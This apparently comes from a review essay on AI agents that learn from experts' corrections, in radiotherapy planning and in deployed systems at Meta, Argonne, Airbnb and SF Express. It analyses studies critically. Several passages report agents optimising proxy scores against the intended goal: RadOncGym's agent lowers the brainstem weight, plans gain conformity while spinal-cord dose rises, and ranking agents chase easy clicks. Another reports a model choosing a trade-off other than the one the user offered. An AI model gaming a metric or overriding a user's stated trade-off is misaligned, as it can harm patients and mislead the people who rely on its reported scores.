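In radiosurgery, a small brain tumour receives a very large dose in one session, so the dose has to fit the tumour closely. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called SAGE on the records of 41 patients. SAGE adjusts the optimiser's priorities, checks the resulting doses and tries again, up to ten times. One version used Llama 3.1 70B, which answers directly, and the other used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before answering.

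A single medical physicist reviewed all the plans. Those that missed a conformity benchmark went back to the agent with a written request to improve conformity while maintaining coverage and respecting the organs' dose limits. The study's protocol fixed the wording of this request, so the reviewer could not adapt it to the patient. Conformity improved with both the reasoning model (p < 0.001) and the non-reasoning model (p = 0.007). The reasoning model improved more, and its median conformity came close to that of the plans doctors had used.

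The agent had little to interpret here because the study used the same number to trigger the request, specify what to change and measure success. The study also had no control group of plans that got a second round of optimisation without the request, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

Nusrat and colleagues give before-and-after values only for conformity, so it is also unclear whether the request made anything else worse. The reasoning model's plans did not differ significantly from the clinical ones in coverage or maximum dose, and they gave less dose to the right cochlea, part of the inner ear. The request therefore seems unlikely to have made anything else much worse, but these comparisons can't show whether some organ doses rose between the two rounds.

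The reasoning model did leave a more useful log. To improve conformity, it placed shell-shaped regions around the tumour and limited the dose there, as experienced dosimetrists do. A planner who disliked the result could read the log and find the step that caused it. Nusrat and colleagues also counted 609 passages about trade-offs between aims in the reasoning model's output, compared with seven in the other model's. But they found these mainly by searching for phrases such as "at the cost of," which have many more chances to appear when a model writes out its reasoning.

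### Requests with several parts

Understanding a request matters more when it has several parts, because the agent may have to sacrifice one for another. Wang and colleagues wrote 50 requests about plans for patients with head and neck cancer. They used 42 to train a small language model, Qwen3-14B, and eight to test it. The agent looks through other plans for the same patient, picks one closer to what the user asked for, and compares its objectives with those of the current plan. It then proposes changes for the user to confirm.

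In one case, the user wanted to protect the left optic nerve and three other organs without losing coverage. Another plan had protected the nerve well with a limit of 26.46 Gy, but its coverage was poor. The trained agent therefore moved the current limit of 54 Gy only a fifth of the way towards it:

0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 26.46 ≈ 48.5 Gy

The highest dose to the nerve fell from 54.6 to 49.1 Gy, and the share of the main target that received the full dose fell from 94.2% to 93.6%. With the untrained model, the nerve's dose barely changed and that share fell to 85.2%.

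The trained model was clearly better in this case, but in four of the eight tests it failed to deliver part of what the user asked for. The table shows three of those four. Coverage is the share of the target that receives the full dose, and the hot spot is the highest dose as a percentage of the prescription.

| Request | Measure | Before | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
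| Improve coverage and spare at least one lens | Coverage | 89.6% | 92.8% | 89.3% |
| | Left lens | 10.5 Gy | 11.0 Gy | 10.0 Gy |
| Improve coverage and reduce hot spots | Coverage | 91.6% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| | Hot spot | 113.3% | 112.1% | 113.7% |
| Spare the left parotid gland and improve coverage | Parotid gland | 30.7 Gy | 30.4 Gy | 21.8 Gy |
| | Coverage | 93.0% | 93.6% | 92.9% |

In the last case, the user had also said that another salivary gland, the left submandibular, could take slightly more dose if necessary. The trained model lowered that gland's dose and reduced coverage, which the user had asked to improve. Wang and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile because it protects the parotid gland, and a doctor might agree, but it differs from the one the user offered.

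Some of these requests may have been impossible to satisfy fully, and a human planner might have done no better. But Wang and colleagues both wrote the requests and judged the results, so we can't tell from the study whether a doctor with the same wishes would have accepted the same compromises.

### Planning without comments

Fully automated planners show what an agent pursues when nobody comments on the plan. Yang and colleagues gave theirs the dose limits that doctors had set in advance for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. For some organs, the doctor had written only "minimize." When a parotid gland with this instruction overlapped the target, human planners had tended to prioritize other organs. The agent took the instruction more literally and kept trying to lower the gland's dose. Its plans spared the parotid glands more consistently. The dose figures therefore look better, but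 the human planners may have understood more accurately what the doctors wanted.

The same study shows that a better conformity index can be misleading. Without the extra knowledge about the optimiser, GPT-4.1-mini's plans had an average index of 1.16 for the high-dose target, compared with 1.39 for the clinical plans. But their highest dose in and around the spinal cord averaged 49.6 Gy, compared with 44.9 Gy for the clinical plans.

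Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*, had agents tune 12 weights to satisfy up to ten fixed criteria for each patient. The score to minimise is the average of

max(dose − limit, 0)

over the criteria, with the sign reversed for targets, which need a minimum dose. The brainstem's limit is 50 Gy, so a dose of 20 Gy and a dose of 49 Gy both add zero to the score. A doctor would normally prefer 20. In 600 runs on 60 patients, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol usually raised the weight of the target with the highest prescription and lowered the weight of the brainstem.

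The agent's plans met 82.0% of the criteria, while the experts' reference plans met 73.7%. Even plans with every weight left at 1 met 77.9%. The simplified treatment model used to simulate the plans may explain part of the gap. But the experts probably also cared about things the ten criteria leave out, which the agent could learn only from a doctor's comments.

### Asking the doctor

None of the three studies of requests reports having doctors rate the revised plans without knowing their source, or asking the people who made the requests whether the new plans were what they meant. Their evidence is that doses and conformity usually moved in the requested direction. Nusrat and colleagues leave ratings by oncologists and physicists to future work.

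Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* that automated scores are insufficient because a case can have several acceptable answers. They describe a blinded study in which five clinicians and four nurses graded replies to patients' messages. The model's replies did especially well on empathy and clarity, while human care teams' replies tended to be more complete and correct.

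A similar test of planning could start with a doctor's comment on a real plan. An agent and a human planner would each revise the plan, and the doctor would compare the two versions without being told which is which. Before seeing them, the doctor should write down what the revision must achieve and what it may sacrifice, because people's criteria can change as they judge. The whole-brain system takes three to four minutes to try each combination of settings, so the doctor could often judge the result in the same sitting.

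## Reports from systems in use

When a doctor asks for a new radiotherapy plan, the change affects one patient, and the doctor can inspect the plan before treatment starts. A correction to an assistant used by a whole organisation also changes the answers other people get, often to questions the expert never sees. Several organisations have described how they handle this in their own systems. They chose their own measures, which rarely included whether the system did what the experts meant.

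### Meta's compliance assistant

Meta collects corrections from the conversations in which experts use its compliance assistant. Each correction then goes through five steps:

1. Agents list every point of substance the expert made and every file the assistant loaded, then read those files to tell missing knowledge from a faulty procedure.
2. Agents draft a small edit and check it for conflicts with existing positions, duplicated material and effects on other files. Another agent reviews the edit independently, and an ordinary program checks for errors such as broken cross-references.
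3. The assistant tries the original case again, with nothing to indicate that this is a test. A separate judge compares the new answer with the expert's feedback, without knowing what changed.
4. The assistant answers a set of older questions, called regression tests, which show whether the edit has broken anything. If the edit fails here or in the previous step, the agents write another.
5. An expert reads the edit and decides whether to accept it. If the expert does, the original case joins the regression tests, so later edits have to preserve the fix.

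The agents have to read the files because the form of a comment, which Meta's first version relied on, can be misleading. Suppose the clinic's nurse says, "The pharmacist handles renewals now." The first version would have added this to the knowledge files because it is a fact. But if a file already contains that fact and the procedure never opens that file, adding the fact again won't help.

Replaying the original case shows whether an edit fixes the problem the expert complained about, but not whether it captures what she meant. An edit that applied only to that case would pass both the replay and the regression tests, so someone has to read the edit to notice that it is too narrow.

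Meta reports "zero regressions" after six weeks of development, but doesn't say how many edits or test questions there were. The loop sends back any edit that fails a regression test, so accepted edits have no detected regressions by design. How much damage could go undetected depends on the number of test questions. If an edit breaks none of n randomly chosen questions, the 95% upper limit on the share of all questions it breaks is roughly 3/n, or 10% for 30 questions and 1% for 300.

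Repeated attempts weaken the tests further. If a useless edit had a one-in-five chance of passing the replay by luck, the chance that at least one of three would pass would be 49% (1 − 0.8³). Meta also says that experts rated the assistant's output useful "almost all the time" and that assessments now take minutes instead of days, but it again gives no counts.

Even so, this is the clearest case of an agent, rather than an engineer, interpreting an expert's correction and turning it into an edit for the expert to approve.

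### Changes with targets named in advance

At Argonne, Jiang and colleagues used experts' feedback to improve AskALCF's diagnoses of bad answers, not the answers themselves. For each bad answer, the system checks whether the search returned enough text to answer the user. If it didn't, the system checks whether any document in the collection contains the answer, which separates a failed search from missing documentation. The system then applies an ordered list of 28 rules to these results and other evidence to identify a cause. An agent audits the diagnosis, but can overrule it only if it came from one of seven kinds of rule.

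Three scientists reviewed the diagnoses, corrected them and wrote down their reasons, and a fourth settled disagreements. They produced 150 labelled cases, although about two-thirds had a label from only one expert. The team used 98 cases to design changes and kept the other 52 hidden.

A person then proposed changes one at a time, naming in advance which cases each change should fix and which it should leave alone. The team tested twelve changes and accepted three.

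| Version | Agreement with experts on the 98 design cases | On the 52 held-out cases | On all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| The auditing agent may overrule certain rules | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Revised tests of search results and of clarifying questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules about clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

The null edits show why it helps to name the cases in advance. One of them changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, but only two diagnoses changed in both. Anyone who looked for successes afterwards could therefore find a few after almost any edit. The second and third accepted changes each raised agreement by only three cases, so the totals alone can't rule out luck.

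The held-out result is also less certain than it looks. Even if none of the 52 diagnoses got worse, an improvement in five of them has a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. The increase across all 150 cases is much too large to be due to chance, but 98 of those cases had been used to guide the changes.

Most of the rejected changes were attempts to alter the auditing agent's conclusion without giving it new evidence. The accepted ones changed how the system interpreted or combined the evidence it had. Telling an agent that its verdict is wrong may therefore achieve little unless someone also works out which piece of evidence misled it.

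Jiang and colleagues tested two repairs offline to see whether the diagnoses were useful. One was a new prompt meant to stop the assistant from asking users unnecessary questions. With GPT-5.6, 37 of 288 replies asked a question, down from 68 in a rerun of the old prompt. But the number of replies that failed to ask a necessary question rose from 17 to 24. An expert who had complained about too many questions might not notice this increase unless someone looked for it.

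The other repair was a new page about AI coding assistants. The share of reference facts that the assistant used rose from 7% to 20% on the questions the page was meant to answer. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 6%. The researchers put the new page directly into the prompt, so the test measures how much the page could help if the search found it.

When Jiang and colleagues wrote their paper, no approved change to the documentation had reached the live system, and people still proposed the changes to the diagnostic rules. AskALCF therefore leaves much more of the engineer's job to people than Meta's assistant does.

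### An objective that rewarded easy clicks

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that another team at Meta built to improve a model for ranking search suggestions. An agent changes the model's code, trains the new version and keeps the change if the score on stored data improves. At first, the score measured how well the model predicted clicks.

The engineers found that this score gave too much weight to "trivially-predictable direct-navigation results." These would include, for example, a suggestion that takes someone to a page they visit every day. A model can get better at predicting such clicks without helping anyone find anything, and higher scores did not reliably lead to better results with live users. The engineers replaced the score with

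L = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

where downstream error measures how badly the model predicts what people do after clicking. The agents then tried to make L as small as possible. The engineers gave downstream error the larger weight because it had tracked live results more closely in earlier experiments.

Over 31 days, the agents tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. In a live comparison, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. It also made results slower to appear, which L did not take into account. The increase in searches may not be a good sign, since people also search again when they haven't found what they wanted. However, Li and colleagues report that engagement after the click moved in the right direction.

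A domain expert probably wouldn't have caught the faulty objective by looking at the model's output. A list with someone's usual page at the top looks right, so an expert would have no reason to complain about it. The engineers found the problem by comparing scores on stored data with the behaviour of live users.

Something similar could happen if the clinic trained its model to predict which message the nurse opens first. The model could score well by learning that she always opens messages about chest pain first. She would approve of those lists, but the model might still not help with the rest of her messages.

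An expert would have a better chance of noticing a flawed objective if someone described it to her in words and showed her which cases accounted for the improvement. A person who knows how people search would quickly see that clicks on a familiar page are poor evidence of good suggestions. An agent could break down the improvement by case, but someone would have to ask for this, because a single score doesn't show which cases improved.

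*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which an agent rewrites the reward. The agent searches user logs for patterns, such as longer watch times for videos that people share, and uses them to revise the formula that produces the ranking model's training labels. Another agent chooses which candidates to test on live users, with limits on how much certain metrics may change. The system automates the choice of objective, which Li and colleagues left to engineers. But it checks its work against business metrics, so it would not detect a user need that those metrics miss, and it does not use comments from experts.

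### Learning from choices and edits

Some systems learn from what experts do as well as from what they say. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of one such system at Airbnb. Forty customer-support workers labelled more than 5,000 cases while answering customers. For each case, they compared two draft replies and recorded whether they would use one and why. They also marked which of the retrieved documents were relevant and added any the system had missed.

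A pipeline used these labels to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write replies. The time between updates fell from three months to weeks. The table compares the original system with two others, one trained on labels that people made separately from live work and one trained on the new labels.

| Measure | Original | Separate labelling | Labelling during live work |
|---|---|---|---|
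| Share of relevant documents in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top eight | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between the model's citations and people's | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The older kind of labelling also gave about half of the improvement in the first row and more than half of that in helpfulness. The live labels may also have had an advantage, because the test cases came from the same live process. The helpfulness score came from language models that agreed with experts' choices only about 80% of the time. But people also preferred the retrained model's replies to the original's, by 60% to 33%, and the rate at which workers adopted its drafts rose by 4.5%.

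A worker's preference for a reply and a decision to send it provide slightly different evidence. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model on replies that workers clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation overlap fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only examples in which the worker had also adopted the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap was 0.137.

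A language model also filtered the labels and removed 34.5% of the examples meant for the reply-writing model. This improved citations, but a worker's feedback might not affect the model's replies. If the clinic's agent used such a filter, it should tell the nurse which of her corrections it had discarded.

*Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* presents a prototype that learns from edits alone. Five visualisation researchers took turns editing research questions that a language model had written. After each round of edits, the system compared the original text with the final version, inferred what the expert knew, and added an entry recording that knowledge to the prompt for later questions. It collected 46 entries.

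Five participants rated the questions from 1 to 5 before editing them. Their average ratings, in the order they took part, were 2.89, 2.89, 3.17, 4.11 and 3.56. The later questions may have been better, but the study had no control group, and the fourth person may have been more generous. The amount of editing didn't fall steadily either, since the third person made the most edits.

A system can easily infer too much from an edit. When one participant deleted the word "granularity", the system stored a preference for "more concise and direct language." The participant may only have thought that the word was wrong in that sentence. Participants could see little of what the system stored, so they had little chance to correct such an inference before it influenced the next person's questions.

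### How much of the engineer's job remains

| System | What people supply | Who turns it into a change | Who or what decides whether to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Corrections in conversation | Agents | An expert, after automatic tests |
| Jiang and colleagues | Labels and written reasons | People | People, after tests on cases named in advance |
| Li and colleagues | An objective and suggestions from engineers | Agents | Engineers, after a live comparison |
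| Wang and colleagues | Business metrics and limits | Agents, which also rewrite the reward | Agents choose what to test on live users |
| Zhao and colleagues | Choices, reasons and missing documents | An automatic training pipeline | Automatic evaluation |
| *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* | Edits | Agents | Nobody |

The search-ranking agents do the most advanced engineering on this list, but they don't interpret what experts say. An organisation could therefore automate nearly all of its model training and still need an engineer to listen to the people who use the model.

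### Readable text and retrained weights

Meta says that an expert can review an edit to a text file in 30 seconds. Nobody can review retrained weights that way, so retraining can have side effects that no one could have foreseen by reading the weights, such as the drop in citation overlap at Airbnb. Airbnb's models did better on both old and recent cases when Zhao and colleagues trained them on a mix of old and new labels than on new labels alone.

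But a model may not follow a written rule. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TellOnce* with preferences taken from real corrections to programming agents, such as a request to delete temporary files. Six models satisfied 31.6% of the checks without rules and 55.0% with the written rules in their prompts. The figure rose to 70.1% when each rule also stated when it applied and a separate step reviewed the agent's work. An expert who reads and approves a rule may therefore wrongly assume that the agent will follow it.

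Turning the rules into ordinary code solves that problem, but the code can be less accurate than the prompted rules on other cases. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps the delivery company SF Express decide who is liable for damaged parcels, using rules learned from auditors' recorded decisions. On the company's main benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 69.8% of the time with the rules in its prompt, while a Python version of the rules was right 79.6% of the time. The Python version also included improvements from 22 days of use, which may explain part of the gap. On a separate set of 139 cases, it scored 74.1%, compared with 77.2% for the rules in a prompt and 82.7% for Claude with no rules.

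When an expert makes a few explicit corrections, it is better to write them down as text, provided that something checks whether the model follows them. Thousands of small choices like those at Airbnb are harder to write down as rules, but retraining can use them. In the experiments with story graders, retraining also worked better than rubrics once there was enough feedback.

### What an expert's approval is worth

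Evidence from these systems suggests that people are not very good at predicting which changes will help. People proposed all twelve changes that the Argonne team tested, and nine failed. At SF Express, a practitioner replaced the 62 learned rules with a four-rule decision tree and skipped the usual tests. Accuracy on held-out cases fell to 67.5%, lower than with no rules. An expert asked to approve that redesign might well have liked it, because four rules are much easier to read than 62.

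Expert approval works better when it follows testing than when it replaces it. Meta's experts see an edit only after it has passed the replay and the regression tests, so they can concentrate on whether it matches what they meant. Thirty seconds may be enough for that, but not for working out how the edit will interact with 200 other files. Showing the expert a few other cases where the edit changes the assistant's answer would help.

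The main drawback is the time the expert must spend. Zha and colleagues estimate that people spent about 70 hours refining the rules at SF Express, while an automated version did similar work for $5 to $10. Its rules were about as accurate on held-out cases as the human-refined ones. At Airbnb, the median times for the four kinds of label add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for a worker who labelled eleven cases. Zhao and colleagues report that these workers were as productive as their coworkers, but warn that the labelling could tire people over a longer period.

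Approval can also become a formality. Auditors at SF Express see the agent's recommendation before they decide, and Zha and colleagues warn that this may bias their decisions towards it. The system then treats those decisions as the correct answers. If the auditors accept a mistake, the system's measured accuracy rises and later versions learn the mistake.

Some organisations reserve the strictest review for the most important changes. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes Google Cloud's system of the same name, in which a domain expert can approve a correction rule for particular cases, but changes to the core rules need approval from several people. In *AURA* (2026), which covers agents that diagnose faults in recommender systems, every released change is instead assigned to a named person. Neither paper measures whether its arrangement catches more mistakes.

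For a tool that affects many people, approving each change seems worth the expert's time while changes are rare. If an agent makes dozens a day, she will probably start accepting them without much thought. It would then be better to let small, reversible edits through if they pass tests, and to ask her about edits that change answers she hasn't seen.

### Tests on new cases

None of these organisations reports a blind test in which the experts who made corrections judged whether different versions of the system handled new cases as they had intended. Zhao and colleagues come closest, training on earlier cases and testing on later ones, with labels from support workers doing their normal jobs. But the scores pool many workers' judgements, so they can't show whether the model learned what any one worker meant.

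The test at Argonne compared the system directly with experts on 52 held-out cases, but only on what caused a bad answer, not on what a good answer would be. At SF Express, the rules got 77.3% of 1,462 new cases right. Approving every claim would have got 76.6% right, because auditors approve most claims, but would have missed every claim that deserved rejection.

Tests with simulated corrections give more direct evidence. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) used reference answers to simulate an expert's corrections on 299 questions. On 1,201 other questions, the share of entirely correct answer tables rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. The accuracy of individual values also rose, from 84.1% to 90.5%, on clinical trials that the system had received no corrections about, so it had evidently learned rules that applied beyond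 the corrected examples.

Zhou and colleagues gave simulated users hidden preferences, let them correct an agent during one set of tasks, and then tested the agent on new tasks without further corrections. In one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated 34.7% of the preferences that applied, compared with 73.6% for the best competing memory system and 99.8% with no memory. The preferences came from fixed profiles and never changed.

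Checks meant to prevent side effects can make it harder for a correction to apply to new cases. In Agent Gym, an agent turns an expert's comment about an invoice into a rule, and a program looks for other invoices that the rule would affect. If it finds any, the agent narrows the rule, for example to a single vendor, and tries again up to three times before warning the expert. But the expert may have wanted the rule to cover those invoices too, and the program cannot distinguish unwanted matches from cases she forgot to mention. The agent should therefore show her one of the invoices before it narrows the rule.
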